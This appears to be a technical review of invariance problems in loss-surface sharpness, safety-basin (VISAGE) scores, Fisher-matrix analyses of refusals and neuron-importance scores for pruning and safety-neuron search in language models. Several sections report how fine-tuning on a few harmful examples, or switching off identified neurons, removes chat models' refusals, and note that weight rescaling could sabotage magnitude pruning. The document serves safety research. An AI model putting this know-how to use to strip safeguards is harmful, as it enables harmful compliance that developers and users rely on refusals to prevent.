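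But sharper CLIP models had smaller gaps, while sharper BERT models had larger ones. Only the BERT result agrees with the old idea that flat minima generalize better. Da Silva and colleagues say that they do not know why the relationship changes sign between tasks, and that this limits the measure as a predictive tool.

The results also depend on whether sharpness is compared with the generalization gap or with test error. The gap is test error minus training error, so a network can have a small gap because it fits the training data poorly. Andriushchenko and colleagues mostly used test error, so a strong correlation between sharpness and the gap does not contradict their finding that sharpness fails to identify the CLIP models with the lowest test error.

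### Flatness after removing the symmetries

*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) strengthens the case for using the quotient in small networks. It attributes part of the degeneracy of the loss surface to the way weights represent a function, rather than to the function itself. In the example network, which is an extreme case, three of the Hessian's four eigenvalues are zero. Two of the zeros come from rescaling the two neurons, and the third comes from shifting part of one neuron's contribution to the other. Moving along any of these three directions leaves every output unchanged, so counting them as flatness would be a mistake.

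*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) defines quotient flatness as the trace of the Hessian on the quotient space. Despite the name, a larger value means a sharper minimum. If the network fits the training data exactly and the loss is half the squared error, quotient flatness equals the average squared length of the output's gradient on the quotient. Similarly, the trace in the worked example was the sum of squares of g.

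Describing each neuron in a two-layer ReLU network by the direction of its incoming weights and a strength removes the effect of rescaling. The strength is the length of the incoming weights times the outgoing weight. The example network and its twin both have strengths 2 and 0.3. At x = 1 the output is the sum of the strengths, so its gradient with respect to them is (1, 1). With Euclidean length in these coordinates, the quotient flatness is 2 for both networks, while adaptive sharpness was 8.18 for both. Both measures are invariant under rescaling, but their values differ because they use different metrics.

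The main use of quotient flatness is to bound how sensitive the function is to its input. Miyagawa proves that

average of ‖∇ₓf(x_i)‖² ≤ K·(quotient flatness) / r²,

where r is the length of the shortest training input. For two-layer ReLU networks, K is the squared largest singular value of the matrix of neuron directions, multiplied by the square of the largest strength if that exceeds 1. In the example network K = 2·4 = 8, so the bound is 16. The true slope is 2.3, and its square is 5.29. For y = ReLU(x) + 0.1·ReLU(13x), with strengths 1 and 1.3, the bound is 6.76. The function and its slope are the same as before, so even here the bound still depends partly on the weights.

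Low input sensitivity implies good generalization under three strong assumptions: most new inputs lie close to some training input, the network is linear near each training input, and the true relationship does not change too quickly. A network that is right on the training inputs and changes slowly around them then cannot be far wrong nearby. Miyagawa tested the resulting bound on networks with four inputs, 25 training points and between 6 and 40 neurons. Of 32 training runs, 28 reached a near-exact fit, and all 28 satisfied the bound. However, the test inputs came from small balls around the training points, so the closeness assumption held by construction. Miyagawa notes that the evidence does not extend to deep architectures, and that the exact identity behind the theory does not hold for cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers and language models use.

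This argument relies on the slope of the function with respect to its input. That slope can be measured without reference to the weights, so no function-preserving transformation can change it. It does depend on the units of the input, as Dinh and colleagues pointed out in 2017. Recording a length in centimetres instead of metres divides the slope by 100, and standard preprocessing can change the slope by different amounts at different inputs. Comparing two networks this way therefore requires giving them inputs in the same form.

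Invariance fixed a fault in sharpness, since rewriting a network with a transformation that the measure covers no longer changes the value. In attention layers, it also revealed a correlation that older measures had missed or understated. But several metrics are invariant, so invariance did not single out one of them, and it did not determine whether a high value is good or bad. In the CLIP models sharper was better, but ranking the BERT models by that rule with the mixed metric would put about 69 percent of the pairs in the wrong order.

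## Safety basins and other tests that perturb the weights

Researchers can also change the weights slightly and measure the effect on a model's behaviour instead of its loss. Since 2024 several groups have done this with refusal, the trained tendency of chat models to decline harmful requests. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, can remove this tendency with as few as ten harmful examples. People who adapt models would like to know beforehand which ones lose it easily.

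### The safety basin and its score

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, moved a model's weights θ along random directions and recorded the attack success rate S, the percentage of harmful requests that the model does not refuse:

f(α) = S(θ + αd̂).

They drew each direction d from a Gaussian distribution and then scaled it layer by layer,

d̂_i = (d_i / ‖d_i‖)·‖θ_i‖,

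where ‖θ_i‖ is the root of the summed squares of the weights in layer i. At α = 0.1, the noise in every layer is therefore a tenth as long as the layer's own weights. They varied α from −0.5 to 0.5, because larger steps broke the models completely. At each point they sent the model 80 requests from AdvBench, a list of harmful prompts, and searched the answers for stock refusal phrases.

The main models were the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. In each, the attack success rate stayed low near the original weights and then rose almost like a step. Peng and colleagues called the region where the rate stayed low the safety basin. Scores on mathematics, history and policy questions changed more gradually.

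Their VISAGE score is the average safety margin,

VISAGE = average of 100 − S(α), over the sampled points where S(α) < 100,

and they took its mean over three random directions. Higher is safer. The condition S(α) < 100 has an odd effect if one applies it literally. Suppose that six of ten sampled points lie inside the basin with S = 0, and four lie outside. If every attack succeeds at those four points, they drop out and the score is 100. If one attack in 80 fails at each of them, S is 98.75, the points count, and the score falls to 60.5. The score is therefore closer to the basin's average depth, which is how Peng and colleagues describe it, than to its width.

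Peng and colleagues checked the score against actual fine-tuning on two models, Llama 2, which scored 85.32, and Vicuna, which scored 73.26. After training on ten harmful examples, Llama 2 complied with 85.2 percent of the 520 AdvBench requests and Vicuna with 89.2 percent. After 100 examples, the figures were 95.4 and 96.7 percent. The model with the higher score complied less often, as predicted, but both complied with the great majority of requests, and two models are a small sample. The score also varies with the set-up. Vicuna scored 77.37 in another comparison in the same paper, and the score of Mistral's older v0.1 model fell from 74.11 to 20.78 when Peng and colleagues removed its system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) without changing the weights.

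### Comparing fine-tuning methods

Later papers use VISAGE mainly to compare ways of fine-tuning a model without losing its refusals. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes Qwen 2.5 7B in four ways on Dolly, a collection of 15,000 ordinary instructions. One is LoRA, which reduces the compute needed by training only small added matrices, and the other three add some protection for refusals. The last column gives the share of AdvBench requests that drew a harmful answer with no noise added to the weights.

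| Method | VISAGE | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 21.1 | 24.7% |
| Vaccine | 28.8 | 19.3% |
| SaLoRA | 32.1 | 3.4% |
| Curvature-aware restoration | 56.1 | 1.5% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns. The score adds information in the last two rows, where the unperturbed models behave almost equally well but one tolerates noise much better.

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measure alignment drift as the original model's VISAGE score minus the fine-tuned model's. They fine-tuned two models on 3,000 Dolly examples, selected by gradient size or at random. Qwen 2.5 7B's score fell from 78.5 to 48.8 with the examples that had the largest gradients (those that push the weights hardest), to 57.0 with random examples, and to 65.5 with examples that had middling gradients. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from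 67.7 to 48.9, 52.8 and 59.3, respectively. Attack success rates, measured without noise added to the weights, rose as VISAGE scores fell, for example from 2.1 to 18.4 percent for Qwen with the largest gradients.

### Which transformations change the score

Peng and colleagues scaled the noise to each layer so that differences of scale between models would not matter. For whole layers this works. Multiply one weight matrix θ₁ by c, and divide the next, θ₂, by c. The norm of the first matrix also grows by c, so the same random draw now gives the noise c·d̂₁, and the perturbed matrix is

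cθ₁ + αc·d̂₁ = c(θ₁ + αd̂₁).

Likewise, the second perturbed matrix is (θ₂ + αd̂₂)/c. The factors c and 1/c cancel, so at every α the perturbed network computes the same function as before the rescaling, and f(α) does not change. The proof requires a separate norm for each matrix and fails if one norm covers a whole transformer layer that contains both.

Rotations also leave the score unchanged on average over random directions, because a rotation preserves both a matrix's norm and the distribution of Gaussian noise. This holds for head transformations in which Λ is a rotation, and for residual-stream rotations provided that the normalization gains are folded in and receive no noise. Adaptive sharpness, by contrast, is invariant under neuron rescaling but not under rotations.

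Rescaling single neurons does change the result. The example network y = 2·ReLU(x) + 0.1·ReLU(3x) has incoming weights 1 and 3, with norm √10 ≈ 3.16. In the rescaled twin they are 10 and 3, with norm √109 ≈ 10.44. The noise on a weight is proportional to the norm of its layer, so its relative size is the norm divided by the weight:

| Weight | Example network | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron, incoming | 3.16 | 1.04 |
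| First neuron, outgoing | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Second neuron, incoming | 1.05 | 3.48 |
| Second neuron, outgoing | 20.02 | 2.24 |

Only the first neuron's weights differ between the two networks, yet the relative noise on the second neuron's incoming weight more than triples.

If w is the list of incoming weights and v is the list of outgoing weights, the derivatives of the output with respect to w at x = 1 are the entries of v. The noise in w has length α‖w‖ and a random direction in two dimensions, so for small α it adds a variance of ½α²‖w‖²‖v‖² to the output. The noise in v adds the same amount, so the output has a standard deviation of α‖w‖‖v‖, which is 6.33α for the example network and 2.33α for the twin. If an output within 0.5 of the correct 2.3 counts as safe, a typical step leaves the basin at α ≈ 0.08 for the example network and α ≈ 0.21 for the twin. The twin is more robust by this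 test, although its largest Hessian eigenvalue is almost eight times as large. Rescaling the first neuron by a c close enough to zero, or by a large enough one, makes the basin arbitrarily narrow.

The same argument applies to W_up and W_down in the gated layers of language models, though rescaling a single neuron has little effect in a large layer. If 10,000 neurons have equal weights, rescaling one of them by 10 raises the norm of W_up by only half a percent. Rescaling half of them by 10 raises the norm about sevenfold, and the noise on the rows that were not rescaled rises with it.

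This result is derived rather than measured, and it does not show how far the scores of trained models would move. A simple experiment would be to rescale the neurons of a public model at random, confirm that its outputs are the same, and compute VISAGE again. Kim found scaling factors near 1 in public models, but they do not answer this question because they describe exchanges of scale between whole matrices, which VISAGE already handles.

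One can repair the test by adding noise to each neuron's incoming row and outgoing column in proportion to that row's or column's norm. The standard deviation in the example is then √8.18·α ≈ 2.86α for both networks. For a head's queries, one can draw noise whose columns have covariance W_Q W_Qᵀ, which transforms correctly under any Λ. Similar noise works for the keys, values and outputs.

### Model families and fine-tunes

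Llama, Qwen and Mistral come from separate training runs, which may distribute scale among neurons differently. A step of α = 0.2 can therefore disturb one family more than another for reasons unrelated to the models' behaviour. Peng and colleagues rank Llama 3 above Llama 2, then Mistral, then Vicuna, but part of that ranking may come from the arbitrary choice among equivalent sets of weights. Their check against fine-tuning used Vicuna v1.5 and the Llama 2 chat model, the most favourable pair because both descend from the pretrained Llama 2.

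The 2026 paper by Bach and colleagues calibrates the range of α for each model, which adds another difficulty. The starting scores of 78.5 for Qwen and 67.7 for Llama may be averages over different ranges, so they are poor evidence that Qwen is more robust. Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Qwen 2.5 7B trained on Dolly scores 21.1 in the 2025 paper and 57.0 with random examples in the 2026 paper, but both the training and the measurement differed.

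Comparing fine-tunes of one base model is safer because they start from the same weights and usually move only a short way. The weight norms of their layers and the balance of scale between neurons are therefore nearly the same, so a given α means nearly the same noise for each. Rescaling all of them in the same way would change every score and could reorder close ones, but a gap like that between 32.1 and 56.1 is unlikely to come from leftover differences in scale. This protection disappears if a method changes the weight norms a lot, or if somebody evens out the weights of one copy before the test. Some dependence on the weights may be welcome when the aim is to predict fine-tuning, because the speed of fine-tuning also depends on them.

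### Directions inside the basin

Random noise does not represent training well, because training moves the weights in particular directions. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the alignment direction as the weights of an aligned chat model minus those of its unaligned base model. It compares the largest safe step along this direction with that along a direction obtained by harmful fine-tuning. The two limits were 0.1287 and 0.0099 for Llama 2, 0.6594 and 0.0149 for Qwen 2, and 0.3069 and 0.0046 for Gemma 2. Yang and colleagues therefore describe the basin as narrow.

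Neuron rescaling multiplies each weight by a fixed factor, so it maps a straight line in weight space to another straight line that passes through the same functions in the same order. A statement such as "the model stays safe until it has moved a tenth of the way back to the base model" is therefore invariant if both models are rescaled by the same factors. The ratio between step lengths in two different directions can change, because rescaling can stretch one direction and shrink the other.

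Rescaling also changes the angles between updates. Suppose one update adds 1 to both the incoming and the outgoing weight of a neuron, and another adds 1 to the incoming weight and subtracts 1 from the outgoing one. Their cosine is 0. After rescaling by 10, the updates that change the function in the same ways are (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1), whose cosine is 0.9998. This weakens the argument that harmful updates are special because they are orthogonal to the alignment direction. Yang and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.0006 for harmful updates and 0.0085 for random ones. But under a formula from Peng and colleagues, two random directions among seven billion weights should have a cosine of about 0.00001, so 0.0085 is not a sound baseline for the whole weight space.

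The training method built on this idea has better support than the geometry. AsFT adds a penalty on the part of each update that is orthogonal to the alignment direction. With 1,000 training examples, a tenth of them harmful, Yang and colleagues found that four models gave harmful answers 7.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 43.1 percent after ordinary fine-tuning, with almost the same accuracy on the task. Penalizing the part along the alignment direction instead did not help. The penalty uses the ordinary dot product, so it would act differently on a rescaled model, but the rate of harmful answers is still a valid measurement of how the trained models behave.

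### The Fisher matrix of refusals

Other work replaces random noise with a formula. Let π(y|x) be the probability that a model gives the answer y to the request x, and let g be the vector of derivatives of log π(y|x) with respect to the weights. The Fisher matrix F is the average of ggᵀ over requests and over answers drawn from the model. If the requests are harmful ones that the model refuses, a small update Δ changes its answers by about

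½ΔᵀFΔ,

measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Directions with large eigenvalues of F are those in which a small step does the most damage to refusals.

Let C be the diagonal matrix of scaling factors in a neuron rescaling. The update Δ becomes CΔ and the Fisher matrix F becomes C⁻¹FC⁻¹, so ΔᵀFΔ is unchanged. The eigenvalues of F can change, for the same reason that those of the Hessian can, although rotations preserve them. Any invertible linear change of parameters preserves the number of nonzero eigenvalues, but it can change the largest eigenvalue's share of the total.

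Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured that share separately for each weight matrix and then pooled the results. The largest eigenvalue held 49.1 percent of the measured total for refusals and 27.1 percent for science questions. They conclude that refusals depend on fewer directions. Rescaling can reverse such a comparison, even though both figures come from the same weights. Suppose two neurons switch on for different inputs, and the Fisher entries of their incoming weights are 4 and 1 for refusals, and 1 and 1 for science. The largest share is then 80 percent for refusals and 50 percent for science. Rescaling the first neuron by 2 divides its entries by 4, which gives 1 and 1 for refusals, and 0.25 and 1 for science. The largest share is now 50 percent for refusals and 80 percent for science, but the ratios of the refusal entries to the science entries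 are still 4 and 1. In general, the eigenvalues of F_science⁻¹F_refusal are invariant where the inverse exists, and they would be a better basis for the claim.

The changes during training are harder to explain by rescaling, because the training was probably too short to rescale neurons enough to produce them. Extra safety training lowered the largest refusal eigenvalues about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised the largest refusal eigenvalue in the last layer's W_down by a factor of 11.2, while the largest science eigenvalue rose by a factor of 1.2. Attack success on the same model rose from 0 to 59.6 percent.

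However, they may have a simpler cause. Guo and colleagues compute g for fixed refusal texts, not for answers sampled from the model. For a single choice between refusing and complying, the squared derivative of log p with respect to the logit is (1 − p)², where p is the probability of refusing. This is 0.0001 at p = 0.99 and 0.25 at p = 0.5. The eigenvalues therefore fall when a model learns to refuse and rise when it stops refusing, even if nothing else about the geometry changes.

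Guo and colleagues also copied the last layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9 percent of the lost preference for refusing. Only the final normalization and the output matrix come after that layer, so a result near 100 percent was almost certain and is weak evidence that the last layer caused the damage.

### The fourth-power law

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, use the Fisher matrix to explain why harmless fine-tuning can damage refusals at all. Their theory has three conditions. A few directions hold nearly all the curvature of F. The gradient of the fine-tuning loss, here called h, starts out almost orthogonal to those directions. But the gradient turns as training proceeds, and it turns towards them with a strength of at least γ. Under gradient flow, the limit of training with very small steps,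 the weights after time t have moved by

−t·h + ½t²·(∇h)h + terms of order t³.

The first term has little component in the sensitive directions, so the second term dominates there and movement along them grows as t². Damage is quadratic in this movement, which suggests that the damage grows as t⁴.

The proof has a gap at this last step. The formula ½ΔᵀFΔ has an error of order ‖Δ‖³, which is order t³ because Δ is proportional to t. For small t this is larger than t⁴, so the lower bound can be negative and therefore uninformative. Growth in proportion to t⁴ is still plausible, because if the first term has no first-order effect on the refusal probabilities, they change in proportion to t² and the divergence in proportion to t⁴. But the coefficient of t⁴ then also depends on how the log-probabilities curve along h, which γ leaves out and which could cancel the effect.

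Springer and colleagues did not measure the growth rate or γ, which they say would take too much compute, so their experiments do not show which models meet the conditions. The claim that collapse is inevitable holds only for models that do. The conditions also depend on how the weights are scaled. Rescaling changes the eigenvectors of F, the angle between them and h, and the path of gradient flow. The change in path is a real difference in how the model would train, while the other two changes are partly a matter of description.

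They measured an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, where Δ is the update that fine-tuning made. This score is invariant if the model is rescaled in the same way before and after training. To make the score practical to compute, they use random signs to compress each matrix's update and gradients to 4,096 numbers. The compression adds a typical error of about ‖g‖‖Δ‖/64 to each product of a gradient g with the update. Rescaling changes the lengths ‖g‖ and ‖Δ‖, so the noise in the computed score still depends on how the weights are scaled.

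Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B, on seven datasets. With full fine-tuning, bad medical advice and risky financial advice produced overlap scores similar to those of openly harmful data, and ordinary tasks produced lower ones. The exception was a set of 100 harmless-looking instructions that other researchers had selected to break refusals. It raised Llama's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70 on a five-point scale, but its overlap score was not unusually high. Computing the score also requires the finished update, so it can replace a test with harmful prompts after training but cannot predict harm beforehand. With LoRA, the relation between overlap and harm was unclear. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions that the original Fisher matrix misses, or that the curvature they could not compute matters more with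 LoRA.

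## Weight norms and neuron importance scores

Many methods rate weights or neurons individually. Engineers use these ratings for pruning, which means deleting parts a model can do without. Safety researchers use them to look for the parts that refusals depend on. The simplest rating is a weight's size. A weight multiplies its input, so a weight near zero passes on almost nothing, and deleting it should do little harm. People also use the combined size of all the weights to measure a network's complexity. A network with small weights cannot change its output quickly as the input changes, which limits how closely it can fit chance details of the training data. Training therefore often includes a penalty on the sum of squared weights.

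The argument about single weights holds only if the rest of the network stays fixed. A neuron with a small incoming weight may have a large outgoing one, and rescaling the neuron increases one weight while decreasing the other by the same factor.

### Scores under neuron rescaling

Let w be one of a neuron's incoming weights, a the neuron's activation (its output after the ReLU), v one of its outgoing weights and L the loss. Rescaling by c replaces w with cw, a with ca and v with v/c. It therefore multiplies the size of each incoming weight, the norm of all the incoming weights and the mean activation by c. It divides the gradient ∂L/∂w by c, as in the calculation for sharpness.

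The product of a weight and its gradient stays the same:

(cw)·(1/c)(∂L/∂w) = w·∂L/∂w.

*SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) derives the product w·∂L/∂w by multiplying each weight w by a switch m, which is 1 if the connection is present and 0 if it is absent. Each weight's score is the absolute value of the loss's derivative with respect to m, divided by the sum of these values over all weights. Reducing m by one percent weakens the connection by one percent whatever the weight's size, so the units cancel. First-order Taylor scores use the same product because deleting a weight changes it by −w, which changes the loss by about −w·∂L/∂w. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) squares this kind of estimate to score whole neurons.

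The path product |w|·|v| is also invariant, because c and 1/c cancel. The table gives the scores of the first and second neurons at x = 1. The gradients are of the output rather than the loss, because the loss gradient is zero where the network fits its data exactly.

| Score | Example network | Rescaled twin |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weight | 1 and 3 | 10 and 3 |
| Activation | 1 and 3 | 10 and 3 |
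| Gradient of incoming weight | 2 and 0.1 | 0.2 and 0.1 |
| Weight times gradient | 2 and 0.3 | 2 and 0.3 |
| Path product | 2 and 0.3 | 2 and 0.3 |

The second neuron ranks higher by incoming weight and by activation in the example network, but the first ranks higher by both in the twin. The first neuron supplies 2 of the output's 2.3 in both networks, as the last two rows reflect. The gradient order is the same in both here, but rescaling the first neuron by 100 would make its gradient 0.02, below the second neuron's 0.1, and reverse the order.

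Lee and colleagues criticize both weight magnitude and scores based on the Hessian for depending on the scale of the weights. Under neuron rescaling, this is true of weight magnitude but not of the classic Hessian score, ½·H_ii·θ_i², if it is computed exactly. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) proves that this score is invariant, since multiplying the weight by c divides the curvature H_ii by c². But computing the whole Hessian takes too much computation, so people estimate its diagonal by multiplying H by a vector of random signs, and the estimate is not invariant. If all the signs are +1, the estimated score of the first incoming weight is 6.1 in the example network and 133 in the twin, while the exact score is 2 in both. Multiplying the random signs by the weights before applying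 H, and multiplying the result by the weights again, would make the estimate invariant. Both networks would then get 4.6, though the estimate would still be noisy.

Scores that are invariant to rescaling are not necessarily comparable between layers. Let w be a neuron's incoming weights and bias, and v its outgoing weights. Since the loss L(cw, v/c) does not depend on c, differentiating it at c = 1 shows that the sum of weight times gradient over w equals the same sum over v. *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (2020) uses conservation laws of this kind to show that the average score in a layer falls as the layer gets larger. Ranking the whole network by score can therefore prune the large layers first, even though rescaling does not change the ranking.

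*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) tested invariance directly by rescaling the 256 neurons before the output of a small image classifier by random factors c between 0.01 and 100. It chose which half of the neurons to keep before and after the rescaling, and measured the overlap between the two sets as the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either. Choosing by the variance of each neuron's activation gave an overlap of 0.346, and choosing by weight magnitude gave 0.359, both close to the one third expected for two random halves. Multiplying the variance by the squared norm of the outgoing weights gave an overlap of exactly 1, because rescaling multiplies the variance by c² and the squared norm by 1/c², which leaves the score unchanged.

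Without the artificial rescaling, the two variance scores performed almost equally well. Asiaee swapped internal activations between inputs and checked whether the halved network still gave the same answers as the full one. The answers matched 67.5 percent of the time with the invariant score and 66.6 percent with plain variance, a difference within the noise. Non-invariant scores can work well when a network's neurons happen to have similar scales, but one cannot tell from the scores alone whether the scales are similar.

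### Wanda and the comparison within rows

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced Wanda, which scores the weight from input j to output i as

S_ij = |W_ij|·‖X_j‖,

where ‖X_j‖ is the norm of input j over a set of sample texts. A large weight on an input that is nearly always zero gets a low score. Wanda then deletes the same share of weights from each row of the matrix, which means that it compares a weight only with others that feed the same output.

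Rescaling a neuron changes the Wanda scores in only one of the two matrices around it. In the matrix that follows the neuron, its outgoing weights shrink by a factor of c while its activation grows by the same factor, so the scores do not change. In the matrix that precedes it, the neuron's row grows by a factor of c while the inputs stay the same, so every score in the row grows by that factor. The order within the row is unchanged, so Wanda deletes the same weights.

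Suppose two neurons have incoming weights (1, 4) and (3, 2), on inputs of equal size. Deleting the lower-scoring weight in each row removes the 1 and the 2. Rescaling the first neuron by 10 changes the rows to (10, 40) and (3, 2), but this method still removes the same two connections. Deleting the two lowest scores across both rows also removes the 1 and the 2 before the rescaling, but after it removes the 3 and the 2, which leaves the second neuron with no input.

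Sun and colleagues compared weights within rows because it worked better in language models, though they saw no such advantage in image classifiers. The intact 7-billion-parameter LLaMA averaged 60.0 percent on seven tasks. Deleting half its weights lowered the average to 54.2 percent using Wanda and 46.9 percent using weight magnitude.

Later adaptations of Wanda often drop the comparison within rows. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) add up the Wanda scores in each row and rank the rows of all matrices in one list, so rescaling a neuron moves its row up or down the list. When they zeroed the lowest-ranked 30 percent of rows in Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity (roughly, the number of tokens among which the model is undecided) rose to about 360,000, compared with about 128,000 for guessing uniformly from Llama's vocabulary. Ranking by mean activation gave about 140,000,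 and a ranking that combined two attribution methods gave 66. Eswar and colleagues ran no rescaling test, and rows of different matrices may differ in size for other reasons, so these results don't show that neuron scale alone caused the failure. Both failed rankings were also almost perfectly reproducible with smaller text samples, so checking that a ranking is reproducible can't replace testing what the rows do.

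### Rotating the residual stream

Once the normalization gains are folded into the weights, rotating the residual stream leaves every neuron's activation unchanged. It rotates the neuron's incoming and outgoing weight vectors, which preserves their lengths but not their individual entries. Rotation therefore tends to change importance scores for single weights but not for whole neurons.

| Score | Neuron rescaling | Residual-stream rotation |
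|---|---|---|
| Size of one weight | changes | changes |
| Norm of incoming weights | changes | unchanged |
| Mean activation | changes | unchanged |
| Gradient of one weight | changes | changes |
| Weight times gradient, one weight | unchanged | changes |
| Wanda | changes, but selects the same weights within rows | changes |
| Path product of two single weights | unchanged | changes |
| Activation times norm of outgoing weights | unchanged | unchanged |

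Comparing scores within rows does not make Wanda invariant to rotations of a neuron's input coordinates. Suppose a neuron reads two uncorrelated coordinates of equal size with weights (2, 0). The second weight has a score of 0, and deleting it changes nothing. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the weights are (1.41, 1.41) with equal scores, and deleting either one changes the neuron's activation. How well Wanda prunes therefore depends on the coordinates in which the model was trained.

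Summing weight times gradient over a neuron's incoming weights also makes it invariant to the rotation, because a rotation preserves the dot product of the weight and gradient vectors. *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) takes absolute values before summing, which breaks this invariance. With weights (1, 1) and gradients (1, −1), the score is 2, but a rotation by 45 degrees turns them into (0, 1.41) and (1.41, 0), and the score becomes 0.

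Scores for single rows of an attention head's value matrix have a similar problem, because a head transformation can mix the rows freely. RoPE limits the mixing in queries and keys to pairs of coordinates.

### Total weight norm and the path norm

The sum of squared weights is 14.01 for the example network and 109.05 for its twin, even though both compute the same function, so the sum cannot measure that function's complexity. The smallest sum that rescaling can produce is 4.6, which is twice the sum of the path products (2 + 0.3).

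Before a normalization layer, the embedding and the matrices that write to the residual stream can all be scaled by the same factor without changing the function or any other weights. Their norm can therefore be brought arbitrarily close to zero or made arbitrarily large. It carries almost no information about the function, although it does affect further training.

For ReLU networks without this kind of normalization, the path norm, introduced by Neyshabur and colleagues in 2015, is an invariant replacement. A path runs from an input to an output through the network's connections, and its value is the product of the weights along it. The path norm is the sum of the absolute values of all the paths, including those that start at a bias. Rescaling a neuron multiplies one weight on each path through it by c and another by 1/c, so the path's value does not change. *Positively Scale-Invariant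 Flatness of ReLU Neural Networks* (Yi, Meng and colleagues, 2019) points out that path values are not independent of one another. Without biases, the number of independent path values is the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons, because each hidden neuron's freedom to rescale removes one. The example network has four weights and two hidden neurons, which leaves two independent path values, 2 and 0.3.

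Gonon and colleagues use paths to limit how far a change of weights can change the output. If no weight switches sign, the change in output at input x is at most

max(1, largest entry of |x|) · (sum of the absolute changes in path values).

Deleting the second neuron in the example network changes its path value from 0.3 to 0. The bound on the output change at x = 1 is therefore 0.3, which equals the actual drop in output. A similar bound based on the sizes of the weight changes would differ between the example network and the twin, and rescaling can make it arbitrarily loose.

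They also turn the path norm into a pruning score. A weight's path magnitude is the sum of the absolute values of all paths through it, which equals the weight times the derivative of the path norm with respect to that weight. This is again weight times gradient, but with the path norm in place of the loss, so computing it needs no data. They pruned a ResNet-18 image classifier, reset the remaining weights to their values from early in training and trained it again. The unpruned network's accuracy was 67.7 percent.

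| Share of weights pruned | 10% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path magnitude | 68.6 | 68.6 | 67.9 | 66.0 |
| Weight magnitude | 69.0 | 68.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
| Weight magnitude after random rescaling | 68.8 | 63.1 | 57.5 | 15.8 |

Path magnitude gives the same result with or without the rescaling, but on the network as trained, plain weight magnitude was slightly better at every level of pruning. The collapse in the last row came from scaling factors of 1, 128 and 4,096, whereas Kim found factors near 1 between matrices in public models. The experiment is good evidence that someone could sabotage magnitude pruning of a model by rescaling its weights, but weak evidence that ordinary training causes the same problem.

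Like adaptive sharpness, the path norm can differ between networks that compute the same function. The network y = 3·ReLU(x) − 0.7·ReLU(x) computes the same function as y = 2.3·ReLU(x), but its path norm is 3.7 instead of 2.3. Gonon and colleagues' theory can include batch normalization, which divides by stored constants once training is over. It does not cover attention, or RMSNorm and LayerNorm, which divide by a number that depends on the input.

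### Neurons and weights linked to safety

Several recent studies use such scores to locate neurons involved in refusals, usually by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, multiply a neuron's mean activation by the norm of its outgoing weights. They keep neurons that score in the top 3 percent of their layer on harmful requests but not on harmless ones. Rescaling neurons or rotating the residual stream doesn't change which neurons are selected. However, the score can miss neurons in gated layers whose positive and negative activations average out. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) measures how much of a neuron's output to the residual stream lies along a "refusal direction". This measure is also invariant, provided the direction rotates with the stream.

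Other scores depend on a neuron's scale. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes a method from 2024 that scores a neuron by the average absolute difference between its activations in an aligned model and in the base model. Rescaling the neuron by c in both models multiplies this difference by c. Dividing the difference by the neuron's typical activation would remove the factor. *NeST* (2026) fits a linear classifier to activations and selects neurons with unusually large coefficients. If an activation grows by a factor of c, the coefficient that gives the same prediction shrinks by the same factor. *NeST* standardizes the coefficients within a layer, which cannot undo this change, so one would have to standardize the activations before fitting. *Tripwire* (2026) objects to this type of selection for other reasons. A neuron may merely correlate with harmful requests, and nothing controls the share of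 false selections.

*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such methods find the same weights when the harmful requests change. Li and colleagues repeated each search with ten datasets and divided the number of weights found every time by the number found at least once. Across four chat models and several thresholds, this ratio was 0.28 to 0.46 for SNIP and 0.55 to 0.72 for Wanda. After they excluded weights that also matter for ordinary requests, it fell to 0.15 to 0.26 for SNIP and 0.25 to 0.37 for Wanda. They conclude that current methods do not reliably identify a stable safety region. The test is strict because a weight must appear in all ten sets to count. Small random sets would have almost no overlap by this measure.

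Rescaling cannot explain the disagreement, because all ten searches used the same weights. For the same reason, Wanda's higher overlap is no evidence that it would select the same weights in a reparameterized model. The method under test ranks Wanda scores within a whole matrix, not within a row, so its selection in the matrices that feed neurons depends on how each neuron is scaled. SNIP's selection does not depend on this scaling, but rotating the residual stream would change both selections. A list of individual weights in a transformer therefore cannot meet Li and colleagues' standard that a safety region be an intrinsic property of the parameter space.

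A causal test gives firmer support to a claim about whole neurons. When Shi and colleagues switched off the neurons they had identified in a Qwen model, the success rate of harmful text-based requests rose from 19.6 to 58.4 percent, much more than when they switched off random neurons. Switching off the same neurons in a rescaled copy would have the same effect, so the result describes the model's behaviour even if the score used to pick the neurons is not invariant.

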